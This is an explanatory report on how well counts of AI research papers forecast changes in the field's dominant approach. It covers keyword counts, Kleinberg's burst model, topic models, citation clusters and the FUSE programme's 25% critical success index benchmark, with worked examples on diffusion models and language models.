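# How Well Publication Trends Predict Changes in the Dominant Approach to AI

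## What it means to predict a change in the dominant approach

Scientific papers form a dated public record of what researchers work on, and analysts have long tried to use it to predict where a field will go next. In artificial intelligence (AI), they count the papers on each topic, look for sudden rises, and ask which technical approach will replace the current one. The question matters to people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive, because anyone who projects the progress of today's methods forward assumes that no other method will displace them. Early notice of a displacement would change the projection.

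### The approaches that have led AI

Until the 1980s, most AI researchers wrote rules by hand that spelled out the logical steps a machine should follow to reach its conclusions. Statistical learning, which spread in the 1990s, replaced the rules with fairly small models that estimate their parameters from examples. Deep learning, which took the lead after about 2012, uses neural networks with many layers that also learn which features of the data matter. Large language models are very large neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, and from about 2020 they could do many tasks they had not been specifically trained to do. More recently, developers have trained these models to reason by working through intermediate steps before answering, and to act as agents that carry out long tasks by browsing the web, calling software tools and running code.

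The later approaches are subsets of the earlier ones. A language model is a deep neural network, and a reasoning agent is nearly always a language model with further training. So a paper on agents may count towards three approaches at once, depending on who labels it.

### Two meanings of "dominant"

An approach can be dominant because it attracts the largest share of research effort, which is reflected in papers, or because the best-performing systems are built on it. Forecasters often switch between these two meanings, though an approach can become dominant in one sense years before it does in the other.

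The most common topic in AI papers can differ from the approach behind the most capable systems, and language models are the clearest case. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) assigned topics to 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. In its count, large language models became the top topic only during 2024, when they passed reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, and by then the most capable general-purpose systems were already language models, about two years before the papers showed the change. Reinforcement learning also became more important to the best systems at about the time it lost first place in the papers, because developers use it to train reasoning models.

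The crossing date also depends on which labels are counted. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 1,296 papers in 2025 under the single label "large language models", but 3,720 with any key phrase containing "language model". For reinforcement learning, they found about 595 under the label alone and 1,202 under the whole family of related terms.

Word counts can also mislead when a phrase fades from titles while developers go on building on the thing it names. Terms stop being new, and attention shifts to other phrases. According to the blog Shape of Code, the share of arXiv paper titles that spell out "large language model" appears to have peaked at the end of 2024, and the blog's author wonders whether the abbreviation "LLM" peaked a year later.

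A finding about research effort can still be useful. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences, describes a shift between 2020 and 2025 from model scale and basic perception tasks towards safety, agents and combining text with images and other media. This shows what people chose to study, but finding out whether agents perform better than what came before requires tests of the systems themselves.

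### arXiv and why AI researchers post there

Most of the counting uses arXiv, a free online repository that the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991. It now holds more than three million papers. Authors upload their own work, and volunteer moderators check that it is on topic and has scholarly value, but nobody reviews it in depth. A paper posted there before a journal or conference has accepted it is called a preprint. The repository's monthly computer science listing, *Authors and titles for December 2025*, has 12,036 entries.

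Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the selective ones accept between 10% and 30% of submissions. A rejected paper waits months for the next deadline, sometimes several times. Sutton and Gong (2017) explain that preprints let authors share results without that wait. In their study of 63 top conferences, 23% of the 2017 papers were on arXiv, up from 1% ten years earlier, and authors had posted more than half of those preprints before or during peer review. In machine learning and theoretical computer science, over 60% of papers were on arXiv, and that share has probably risen since. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors posted over a quarter of the 2023 submissions to ICML, a machine learning conference, before the submission deadline and over half before the reviews came back.

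In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 15 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction why they post preprints. Thirteen mentioned visibility, since a paper is easily lost among the thousands at a conference. Nine described posting as the norm, and seven complained of slow review. Many also feared that someone else would publish the same idea first. One recalled two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart, either of which would have lost its claim to novelty without the date stamp.

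These habits make arXiv a fast but uneven source for forecasters. *TopVenues* (2026) found arXiv preprints for only 29.2% of the 2,537 papers from four leading computer security conferences in 2024 and 2025. If security researchers began posting preprints routinely, security topics would seem to surge on arXiv even if the research itself had not changed.

### Counts, shares and surges

The simplest measure of a topic is its raw count, the number of papers on it in a year. Nearly every raw count rises because AI publishing as a whole has grown so fast. Publication share corrects for this growth by dividing the number of papers on the topic by the number of all papers in the same collection that year. Raw count and share can move in opposite directions. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) surveys papers that propose tests for language models. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the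 same months of 2026, the number of tests in mathematics and formal reasoning rose from 210 to 528, but their share fell from about 12.5% to 9.2%. Tests of agents and tool-using systems rose on both measures, and their share grew from 9.0% to 28.3%.

A forecast also needs a rule for what counts as a surge. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities, which are clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. They then defined exceptional growth by

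growth rate = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them),

where the target year is three years after the forecast and the peak year is the year of the community's highest share up to the forecast. Growth is exceptional if the rate exceeds 1.08, a gain of 8% a year. Measuring from the peak stops a community from qualifying merely by recovering from a dip. In one of their examples the share grew by 14.8% a year from the forecast date but by only 6.3% a year from the earlier peak, so it failed.

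Khanbayov and Kurban say a topic "explodes" if its raw paper count at least triples from its 2022 level at some point in the next three years. The total number of papers in their collection grew 2.27-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic that merely kept its share would have more than doubled. For a topic to triple by 2025, its share had to grow by just under 10% a year, which is not far from the 8% rule, even though tripling sounds much stricter.

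### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an analyst follows 200 topics, 20 of which later surge. The analyst's method flags 40 topics in advance, and 12 of those surge.

| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 (hits) | 28 (false alarms) | 40 |
| Not flagged | 8 (misses) | 152 (correct rejections) | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate is the fraction of all topics that surge, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. Precision is the fraction of flagged topics that surge, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. Recall is the fraction of surging topics that the method had flagged, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision means little without the base rate, because an analyst who flagged topics at random would be right 10% of the time on average, a third as often as this method.

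The share of all calls that were correct is a misleading measure here because surges are rare. The method classified 12 surges and 152 non-surges correctly, which makes it 82% accurate, but an analyst who never flagged a surge would be 90% accurate. The same problem arose in weather forecasting in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army began issuing tornado forecasts. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, but that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

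The critical success index (CSI) avoids this problem by leaving out correct rejections. It divides hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which here gives 12 ÷ (12 + 28 + 8), or 25%. Finley's forecasts score 23%. Glahn (2005) gives a practical reason for leaving out correct rejections when scoring tornado warnings: nobody knows how many times a forecaster rightly issued no warning, and that number would dominate any score that included it. Research topics pose a similar difficulty, since an analyst can create any number of uneventful topics by dividing the literature more finely.

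CSI follows directly from the other two measures:

1 ÷ CSI = 1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall − 1.

The critical success index (CSI) falls steeply if either precision or recall is poor, and it also depends on the base rate. Flagging all 200 topics in the example gives a recall of 100% and a CSI of 10%, which equals the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, the same strategy would score 1%, so a CSI is hard to interpret without its base rate.

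Lead time is the interval between a usable signal and the event it is meant to predict. Khanbayov and Kurban put it at one to three years in five past cases, measured from a topic's first appearance at scale to its surge in papers across several conferences. An analyst who spotted language models in the conference papers of late 2022 would have had a signal two years before the topic led the paper count, but no lead over the change in the best systems, because ChatGPT came out at about the same time. Klavans and colleagues think the practical range is three to four years ahead, because publication delays make forecasts of less than two years impractical and the structure of research changes too much beyond five.

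Hindsight leakage also distorts scores. It happens when information from after the forecast date gets into the data, the vocabulary or the choice of rule. An analyst who tests a method on 2018 data with a keyword list from 2025 will include "large language model" because it later mattered. Klavans and colleagues describe a subtler leak. When they grouped papers from 2010 into communities, the algorithm used 39 million citations from papers published afterwards. They estimate that later citations would move less than 1% of papers between communities each year, but they still put more trust in forecasts dated after the grouping was complete.

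### The 25% benchmark

The usual standard for how good a forecast has to be comes from FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2017. After trying many scoring schemes and consulting potential users, its organisers chose a target in which one third of the flagged topics prove right and half of all the topics that surge are flagged. By the formula above, that gives a CSI of 25%. The invented method has the same CSI, with slightly lower precision and higher recall.

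Klavans and colleagues, one of whom had been the programme's first manager, adopted this threshold and compared it with forecasting a major storm three days ahead. Analysts and officials needed a standard they could understand, and most people know that such storms are hard to predict but that an uncertain warning can still justify boarding up windows or changing travel plans. An unreliable three-year forecast of research might be useful in the same way.

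The comparison with weather forecasting is loose. In the journal article, Klavans and colleagues describe being right one time in three and missing half of the storms as roughly the state of the art in three-day forecasting. In the preprint, they instead present those figures as the least that would be useful to an analyst, and call the resulting critical success index (CSI) of 25% somewhat better than three-day forecasts of extreme weather usually achieve. For the weather comparison they cite *Extreme Quantitative Precipitation Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, in which Sukovich, Ralph and colleagues (2014) scored US forecasts of the heaviest 1% and 0.1% of daily rainfall and warned that CSI gives lower scores to rarer events. Surges in research are more common than such rainfall. Among the larger computing communities that Klavans and colleagues tested in one model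 for 2014, 172 out of 3,261 (5.3%) grew exceptionally, so a score of 25% there is easier to achieve than 25% on the heaviest rainfall, though still far better than chance.

Klavans and colleagues set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of communities that actually surged. This also favours the method, because a forecaster could not know that number in advance and would have to estimate it from earlier years.

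### Where the two views part

People who treat publication trends as an early warning start from a hypothesis that IARPA states on its page *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, that emerging technologies leave discernible traces in public papers and patents. On this view, researchers try an idea, colleagues adopt and cite it, and publication and citation counts rise before most people notice.

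On the opposing view, publication counts change because researchers respond to a striking system that a laboratory has already released. In *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a study of papers that evaluate language models, the median age of the models at publication was 218 days for preprints and about 500 for journal articles and conference papers. Slow review explains only part of the delay, since the models were already a median of 299 days old when journals received the manuscripts. This is suggestive evidence at best, because nobody can evaluate a model before it exists, and papers that propose new methods might still appear before the systems that use them.

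People disagree about timing partly because they disagree about which event to predict. A signal can come before a surge in papers but after the system that caused the surge. Most published scores come from tests on past data, where it is hard to rule out that later information leaked into the prediction, and sceptics doubt that the same methods would do as well on events that have not happened yet. The two sides also disagree about whether public papers still reflect the most advanced work. Even a method that worked well on the literature of 2015 would fail if the companies that build the best systems no longer publish how they build them.

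## How keyword counts, bursts, topic models and citation clusters turn papers into trends

To forecast from papers, analysts must first sort them into topics and measure the size of each topic year by year. They usually do this by counting keywords, running a burst-detection algorithm, fitting a topic model, or grouping papers that cite one another. The choice matters because two reasonable procedures applied to the same papers can give dates two years apart for the same surge.

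### Counting keywords

To count keywords, an analyst chooses a collection of papers, lists words for each topic, and counts the papers that match each list each year. The analyst can report the result as a raw count or as a share of that year's papers.

Diffusion models make a convenient example because they rose so fast. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted images, and can then make a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. Khanbayov and Kurban found next to no papers on them before 2022 at the five conferences they studied. The approximate counts after that are:

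| Year | All papers | Diffusion-model papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | 128 | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 757 | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 1,696 | 11.8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 2,101 | 10.6% |

In 2025 the raw count rose by 24%, but the conferences accepted 38% more papers in total, so the topic's share fell. The topic may have peaked, but a single year of decline is weak evidence.

Some of that fall may come from a change of name. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion as a way of turning noise into images, and researchers often treat the two as one family. *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (Sakamoto and Sakamoto, 2026) analyses diffusion and flow-matching models together, and deeplearning.ai's newsletter page *Diffusion Models* includes an article on a flow-matching video generator. Khanbayov and Kurban count flow matching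 as a separate topic, with 1 paper in 2023, 30 in 2024 and 118 in 2025. If all of these are added to the diffusion papers, the share still falls, but by less, from 12.0% to 11.2%.

Every keyword count is limited to terms that exist when the analyst writes the list. At ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, Khanbayov and Kurban found 5 papers under "large language models" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Authors had already been writing about the idea as "pre-trained language models", a label that peaked at ACL in 2021. An analyst tracking that older label would have seen it decline just as language models were taking over.

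A topic can also go by several names at once. Khanbayov and Kurban extracted phrases with KeyBERT, which picks out the phrases closest in meaning to the whole text. They then merged variants using a fixed vocabulary for each conference, but some variants stayed separate. In their popularity ranking, "large language model" is first and "large language models" second, while "diffusion model" is third and "diffusion models" fifth. Work on AI agents is split among "agent", "agents", "LLM agents" and "multi-agent system", whose counts grew between 4.3-fold and 11-fold in 2025. Each label is small, but together they cover more than 150 papers. Splitting a topic like this can change the result of any rule that sets a minimum or maximum size, including the early-warning test that Khanbayov and Kurban built on these counts.

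Merging more terms creates the opposite problem, because one word can have several meanings. "Diffusion" can also mean the spread of heat through a metal or of a rumour through a social network, and "agent" can mean a chemical. In *Measuring scientific buzz*, a study of keywords that authors attached to AI papers, Vasan and West (2018) combined spelling variants such as "neural network" and "neural-network" but deliberately stopped there, since the same keyword can mean different things in different contexts. Any list of terms will miss some papers that use a new name, include some papers on other subjects, or both.

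### Kleinberg's burst model

An analyst looking at a rising line on a chart still has to judge when the rise became a surge. In *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, Kleinberg (2002) proposed a model for calculating this. Kleinberg wanted to organise a large archive of personal e-mail and noticed that messages on a topic come in flurries, for instance around grant proposal deadlines. Conference papers arrive in batches rather than one at a time, so Kleinberg wrote a separate version of the model for them.

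Suppose there are n batches, one for each year. In a given year, r papers out of d concern the topic. Over the whole period, the topic accounts for R papers out of D. The model assumes that the topic is always in one of two states:

- in the base state, each paper has probability p0 = R/D of being on the topic;
- in the burst state, the probability is p1 = s × p0, where the analyst chooses s, often 2.

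Each year has a cost in each state. The cost is the negative logarithm of the binomial probability of finding r relevant papers out of d:

cost in state i = −ln[ (d choose r) × p_i^r × (1 − p_i)^(d − r) ].

For each year, a state gets a low penalty if it makes that year's count likely and a high one if it makes the count unlikely. Entering the burst state adds a penalty of γ ln n, with γ usually set to 1, and leaving it adds none. The algorithm then finds the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty. The entry penalty keeps a single high year from counting as a burst unless its count is high enough to outweigh the penalty, and it lets a real burst continue through a year with a middling count.

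The term "d choose r" is the same in both states, so it cancels when one compares them. Treating a year as part of a burst therefore saves

saving = r × ln(p1/p0) − (d − r) × ln[(1 − p0)/(1 − p1)].

Kleinberg ranks bursts by weight. Each paper on the topic during a burst adds to its weight, and each paper on something else subtracts from it.

Kleinberg ran the model with s = 2 on every word in the titles of two database conferences from 1975 to 2001, without removing common words first. Nearly all of the 30 heaviest bursts were recognisable technical terms, such as "relational", "object-oriented" and "web". But some reflected writing habits. "Base" burst from 1975 to 1981 largely because authors wrote "data base" as two words, and "database" burst from 1982 to 1987. Someone unfamiliar with the field might mistake this change in spelling for a change of subject. In the titles of two theory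 conferences, "how" burst from 1982 to 1988, when titles beginning "How to" were in fashion.

### One surge, three starting dates

The diffusion-model counts show how the method works, and also how far its dates depend on when the analyst runs it. Take all nine years from 2017 to 2025, treating the years before 2022 as zero. There are 4,682 diffusion papers out of 80,814, so p0 is 5.79% and, with s = 2, p1 is 11.59%. Each diffusion paper adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the saving, and each other paper subtracts 0.0635. For 2023 this gives

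757 × 0.693 − 11,364 × 0.0635 = 525 − 721 = −197.

The burst state fits 2023 worse than the base state does, so 2023 stays in the base state, even though diffusion papers grew almost sixfold that year. The burst state fits better by 1,176 − 806, or about 370, in 2024 and by about 333 in 2025. The penalty for entering the burst state is only ln 9 = 2.2, so the burst starts in 2024.

An analyst running the same calculation at the end of 2022 would have had 34,494 papers, 128 of them on diffusion models, so p0 would have been 0.37% and p1 0.74%. The saving for 2022 would have been 89 − 32 = 57, well above the entry charge of ln 6 = 1.8, so the algorithm would have flagged a burst that same year. The table gives the result for each possible date of analysis. The break-even share is the share above which a year fits the burst state better than the base state.

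| Run at the end of | Papers so far | Diffusion papers so far | Base rate p0 | Break-even share | Burst starts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34,494 | 128 | 0.37% | 0.54% | 2022 |
| 2023 | 46,615 | 885 | 1.90% | 2.74% | 2023 |
| 2024 | 61,014 | 2,581 | 4.23% | 6.12% | 2023 |
| 2025 | 80,814 | 4,682 | 5.79% | 8.39% | 2024 |

The burst's start year moves because the base rate is the topic's own average over the period, and each new year of heavy publication raises it. With data through 2025, the early years no longer stand out from the later ones. The result with data through 2024 is a close call, since the share in 2023 was 6.25% and the break-even was 6.12%. The undercount before 2022 hardly matters, because even twenty diffusion papers in 2021 would leave every start year unchanged.

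A start date read off a chart of the whole period describes the shape of the curve, not when an analyst would have been alerted. Using that date to calculate lead time would understate the method's speed by two years in this case. I expect the same for any topic that keeps growing until the data end.

The date can also move the other way. If a topic surges and then fades, the quiet years that follow lower its average, and years that had seemed ordinary can become part of the burst. Software can shift a date as well. The documentation for *BURST DETECTION*, a Python package that implements the method, gives an example with ten periods. The topic accounts for 6 items out of 10 in the fourth period and 7 out of 10 in the fifth. With the base rate taken over all ten periods, the saving is 1.27 in the fourth and 2.69 in the fifth, and the entry charge is ln 10 = 2.30. The charge applies only once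 to a burst that covers both periods, and that burst saves more than one in the fifth alone, so the best sequence starts in the fourth. The package starts the burst in the fifth, evidently because it does not go back to revise earlier periods.

The early flag for diffusion models in 2022 is also less impressive than it looks, because any phrase that was absent until 2022 and then appeared in just five of that year's 8,733 papers would have saved 2.2, enough to cover the charge and count as a burst. Vasan and West found that nearly 80% of new AI keywords did not last beyond the year they first appeared, and that only about 9% ever appeared in more than four papers. An analyst using these settings at the time would have flagged diffusion models immediately, along with many phrases that soon disappeared.

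The usual remedy is to set a minimum size, but this can introduce hindsight. Vasan and West ran Kleinberg's algorithm only on keywords that appeared in at least 20 papers, which left 2,770 of some 150,000 keywords from 1990 to 2016. That is sensible for a history, but in 1995 nobody could know which keywords would eventually reach 20 papers. Their heaviest burst by far was "neural networks", from 1991 to 2000, long before neural networks came to dominate AI. The later bursts they single out include "extreme learning machine", "sparse representation" and "particle swarm optimization", none of which went on to lead the field.

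The choice of s also affects which years count as a burst. With s = 3, the break-even share for diffusion models over all nine years rises to 10.7%, just above the 2025 share of 10.6%, so the burst covers only 2024. Kleinberg found that s = 2 worked well for conference titles, but that 8 or 16 worked better for presidential State of the Union addresses since 1790, where small values often produced bursts lasting several decades. An analyst who tries several values and keeps the one that gives sensible bursts is using knowledge of what happened. Because the burst rate cannot exceed 100%, a topic that averages more than half of all papers can never burst with s = 2.

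### Bursts of citations

The same calculation works on citations if one counts the papers that cite a particular work instead of the papers that use a particular word. CiteSpace, a free program for mapping scientific literature, made this popular. *The Structure and Dynamics of Co-Citation Clusters* (2010), by CiteSpace's developer Chen with Ibekwe-SanJuan and Hou, describes how the program uses Kleinberg's algorithm to detect whether and when citations to a reference surged.

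Citation bursts avoid some of the trouble with vocabulary, since researchers can rename an idea and still cite the paper that introduced it. But they lag behind that paper, because researchers have to read it, do their own work and publish it. In *ctDNA- and cfDNA-based liquid biopsy in bladder cancer and urothelial carcinoma* (2026), a CiteSpace analysis of research on blood and urine tests for cancer, the five strongest bursts all began one or two years after the cited paper came out. The analysis also required a burst to last at least two years, so a burst that began in 2023 for a 2021 paper could not have been reported before the 2024 data were in. AI researchers post preprints and may well cite faster, but the minimum duration would delay detection in any field.

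Analysts commonly read citation bursts as signs of an emerging topic, as *Gamification and Cognitive Factors* (2026) notes in explaining its own use of them. But a burst can also occur when an outside event makes old research relevant again. Chen and colleagues give the example of studies of the Oklahoma City bombing, which researchers suddenly began to cite after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

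CiteSpace tries to pick out new ideas by combining bursts with a paper's position in the network of citations. Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper lies on the paths that connect other papers, so a work that links two otherwise separate groups scores highly. The program's novelty score, sigma, is

sigma = (centrality + 1)^burstness.

A paper with no bridging role scores 1 however strong its burst is. Chen and colleagues report that prize-winning research tended to have the highest scores in earlier case studies. This is encouraging, but the case studies covered work already known to be important, and a fair test would also count high-scoring papers that had little later influence.

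### Topic models

Topic models do not require the analyst to supply a word list. The standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003. It treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words, ignoring word order. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and the computer infers from the papers which topics could have produced them.

One common way of doing this is Gibbs sampling. The computer first assigns every word in every paper to a topic at random. It then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each, choosing a topic with a probability roughly proportional to

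(share of the paper's other words now in that topic) × (share of that topic's words that are this word).

After many passes, words that tend to occur together end up in the same topic. Suppose a paper contains the word "agent", and 20 of its other words are currently assigned to a topic about reinforcement learning and 5 to a topic about chemistry. If "agent" makes up 2% of the words in the first topic and 1% in the second, the weights are 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so the model assigns "agent" to reinforcement learning with a probability of 89%. If the paper instead had 20 chemistry words and 5 from reinforcement learning, the model would assign "agent" to chemistry with a probability of 67%. A topic model can therefore separate two meanings of a word, which a keyword count cannot do.

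Griffiths and Steyvers (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, applied a topic model to abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They chose the number of topics by Bayesian model selection, comparing how probable the abstracts were under models with different numbers of topics. They then tracked the topics over time to identify "hot topics". The approach has since become a standard way of describing trends, but finding that a topic has been rising does not show that it will continue to rise.

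The topic-model study most relevant to AI is Hall, Jurafsky and Manning's history of computational linguistics, *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008). They fitted LDA to about 12,500 papers and measured each topic's strength in a year as its average share across that year's papers. Probabilistic methods rise in their model from about 1988, early in the change from hand-written rules to statistical learning. Of the ten 1988 papers most strongly associated with probabilistic models and classifiers, nine had appeared at conferences rather than in the field's journal. Six either dealt with speech or came from authors who had worked on speech recognition, a branch of engineering that already used statistics, so the papers also show where the new approach came from.

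A topic model would not necessarily have given warning in 1988. Hall and colleagues fitted theirs to the whole collection, including the many papers on probabilistic models from the 1990s and 2000s, and these later papers made the topic large and distinct enough for the algorithm to find. With only the papers up to 1988, the algorithm would probably have scattered the few relevant ones among other topics. The topics also depended on the researchers' judgement. They ran the model with 100 topics, kept the 36 they found relevant, chose seed words by hand for 10 more, and used all 46 as the starting point for a new run. This was reasonable for a history, but it relied on knowing in 2008 what the field's main subjects had turned out to be.

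Their results also depend on which papers were in the collection. Applied research appeared to jump around 1990, and they traced the jump to speech recognition, which was prominent from 1989 to 1994. In those years, the collection included papers from a speech and language workshop sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The topic shrank when the workshop ended, so researchers had not necessarily taken up speech in 1989 or dropped it in 1995.

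Ordinary LDA does not use dates. Blei and Lafferty's 2006 dynamic topic model starts each year's topics from those of the year before and lets them drift. It can therefore follow an idea as its vocabulary changes, which would help with a case like "pre-trained language models". But Hall and colleagues decided against it because it penalises large changes from one year to the next. This is a serious drawback for anyone looking for a sudden change of approach, which the model tends to spread over several years.

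### Clusters of papers that cite one another

The last method groups papers by their citations, mainly in one of two ways. Co-citation analysis, which CiteSpace uses, treats two works as similar if later papers often cite them together. If 40 papers cite the first, 90 cite the second and 30 cite both, Chen and colleagues' measure of similarity is 30 ÷ √(40 × 90) = 0.5. Direct citation links a paper to the papers it cites and to those that cite it. A new paper has links as soon as it appears, through its own reference list, whereas under co-citation it has none until other papers cite it. This makes direct citation better suited to forecasting, and Klavans and colleagues used it to build their research communities.

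The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, sorts more than 287 million articles into nearly 92,000 such clusters, according to the *Documentation* of its research clusters. It uses the Leiden algorithm, which looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, meaning the fraction of links that fall inside clusters minus the fraction expected by chance. If 90 out of 100 links fall inside one of two equally connected clusters, and chance alone would put 50 there, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. ETO also forecasts each cluster's growth from four indicators.

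The algorithm starts from random groupings, so different runs can put the same paper in different clusters. To reduce this, ETO runs it five times and discards any link between two papers that end up together in fewer than three of the runs. It also leaves young papers out of the main calculation. An article helps to shape the clusters only if it meets one of two conditions:

- it is more than four years old and cites at least ten others;
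- it is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one article and is cited by at least one.

ETO then deletes clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moves those articles elsewhere. Finally, it adds each newer paper to the cluster it is most strongly connected to.

The age limit on the papers that define ETO's clusters makes it harder to spot a new approach. ETO last redrew the clusters around summer 2025, setting their boundaries with papers no newer than about the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out. ETO adds papers on any approach that began later to existing clusters, where they may look like growth in an older topic or be spread too thinly to notice. The new approach can get its own cluster only when ETO next redraws the boundaries, and by then the approach may be several years old.

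Redrawing the clusters also changes their past statistics because, as ETO warns, articles may switch clusters as they gain citations. Klavans and colleagues put this movement at less than 1% of papers a year, but the papers most likely to move are presumably recent ones with few citations, which matter most to a forecast. In December 2025 ETO also began linking articles with similar titles and abstracts, as well as those that cite one another. This should help to group researchers who work on the same thing without citing each other, but growth figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

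Citation clusters mostly avoid the vocabulary problem because they do not depend on a name, but they have trouble with topics that split or merge. ETO's *Documentation* for its Map of Science, the public tool for browsing the clusters, describes the map as a snapshot that does not capture branching or merging over time. If half of a community leaves to start something new, the map may show two clusters that seem to have always been separate. ETO also advises caution with data from the last one or two years, because its sources take time to add new papers. Using shares corrects for this delay only if papers from every field arrive equally late.

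## The view that publication records give early warning

The case for early warning rests on a claim about how scientists organise themselves. Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack of SciTech Strategies, a firm that maps the scientific literature, and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University draw this claim from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn thought that scientists work in communities of perhaps a hundred people, each focused on a particular problem, and that people could identify these communities partly by looking at who cites whom. Klavans and colleagues add that few communities form or die relative to the total number. When someone makes a discovery, existing communities apply it to problems they already have, and researchers from neighbouring communities move in.

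If that is right, an analyst can predict the change without foreseeing the discovery, by noticing which existing communities are attracting researchers while many have yet to move.

Their example is graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In 2004 physicists found a scalable way to make it, and several communities that already studied graphite could use the discovery quickly. Over the next several years many researchers moved into these communities, mostly from work on carbon nanotubes, single crystals and electronic properties, and many of the communities they left declined. New communities later formed around uses of graphene such as batteries, but their members were established researchers who already had the infrastructure to switch.

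The example is good evidence about where the researchers came from but weaker evidence about forecasting, because Klavans and colleagues work backwards from a known success, and nobody in 2003 could have predicted graphene's rise from the graphite papers. At most, the theory offers a warning after the discovery and before the migration is complete.

### What the FUSE programme tried

The National Science Foundation in the 1960s and DARPA in the 1990s ran programmes that studied emerging research case by case, in areas policymakers already cared about. IARPA's later FUSE programme funded several independent teams to search all of science and technology, in English and Chinese, and to give analysts two to five years' notice of areas worth a closer look.

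The teams had trouble deciding how to check their results. Sometimes they ranked groups of documents by how strongly a topic seemed to be emerging and compared the ranking with expert opinion. At other times they ranked technical terms and looked at how often authors later used them. Tiny changes in small counts produced enormous growth rates, results depended on where the teams set the threshold for "emerging", and future information leaked into the training data. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) reports that no team fully met its accuracy requirements (the standard behind the 25% CSI benchmark) during the programme. So the best evidence for early warning comes from work done after FUSE ended.

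### How the 2020 method works

Klavans and colleagues drew two maps of science from Scopus, a large commercial database. The first covers papers up to 2012 and divides them into 91,726 communities. They later added papers up to 2017 to these communities without redrawing the boundaries. The second map covers papers up to 2018, uses a better clustering algorithm and has 104,677 communities. For each community and year, they forecast whether it would show exceptional growth over the next three years, making well over a million forecasts in all.

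The growth threshold of 8% a year comes from business, where portfolio analysts have long used revenue growth of 10% a year to pick out promising markets. Since the scientific literature grows by roughly 2% a year, a community whose share of all papers grows by 8% a year publishes about 10% more papers each year.

They tested ten indicators. Four described where a community was in its life cycle, three measured its presence in leading journals, and three measured its size. They used probit regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and added one indicator at a time, starting with the strongest, until the next one no longer helped much. Four survived:

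- Stage is 1 ÷ (years since the community's share peaked + 1), so a community at its peak scores 1 and one that peaked the year before scores 0.5.
- Paper age is the average of 1 ÷ (age + 1) over the community's papers from the past ten years. If half of them came out this year and half four years ago, the score is (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6.
- Change in reference age compares how recent the works cited in this year's papers are with the community's own ten-year average. Klavans and colleagues included it to catch mature communities that have just found something new.
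- Top-journal papers is the number of articles this year in the 250 journals with the highest citation scores.

The size of a community added almost nothing once these four were in. After converting each indicator to standard deviations from the average, Klavans and colleagues combined them as

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper age + 0.100 × change in reference age + 0.113 × top-journal papers.

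In 2014, for instance, the community working on software-defined networks, in which central software controls how data moves through a network, had standardised values of 3.47, 5.03, 0.54 and 3.12. Its score was 1.01 + 2.38 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 3.80, the highest in computing. Nearly 90% of that score comes from stage and paper age, which both measure whether the community has been growing recently.

The score thus mostly measures momentum, which does help predict growth. In 2013 the first map had 27,302 communities that published at least 20 papers that year. Of these, 1,177 later grew exceptionally, and 967 of those were at their peak share when the forecast was due. An analyst who simply flagged every community at its peak share would have had a precision of 18%, a recall of 82% and a CSI of 17%. The full score has a CSI above 25% for the same year, so the other three indicators also help.

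### How often the forecasts were right

Later citations leak hindsight into every scored forecast from the second map. They don't affect the first map's forecasts for 2013 and 2014, because those forecasts date from after the last papers used to draw the map.

The results below are the 2014 results on the first map for communities with at least 20 papers. The base rates and CSI are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

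| Field or discipline | Communities | Surged | Base rate | Precision | Recall | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing technology | 3,261 | 172 | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% | 35% |
| Computer vision and language (part of computing) | 522 | 43 | 8.2% | 50.8% | 76.7% | 44% |
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% | 38% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% | 26% |
| Civics (politics, law, economics, management) | 4,473 | 155 | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% | 13% |

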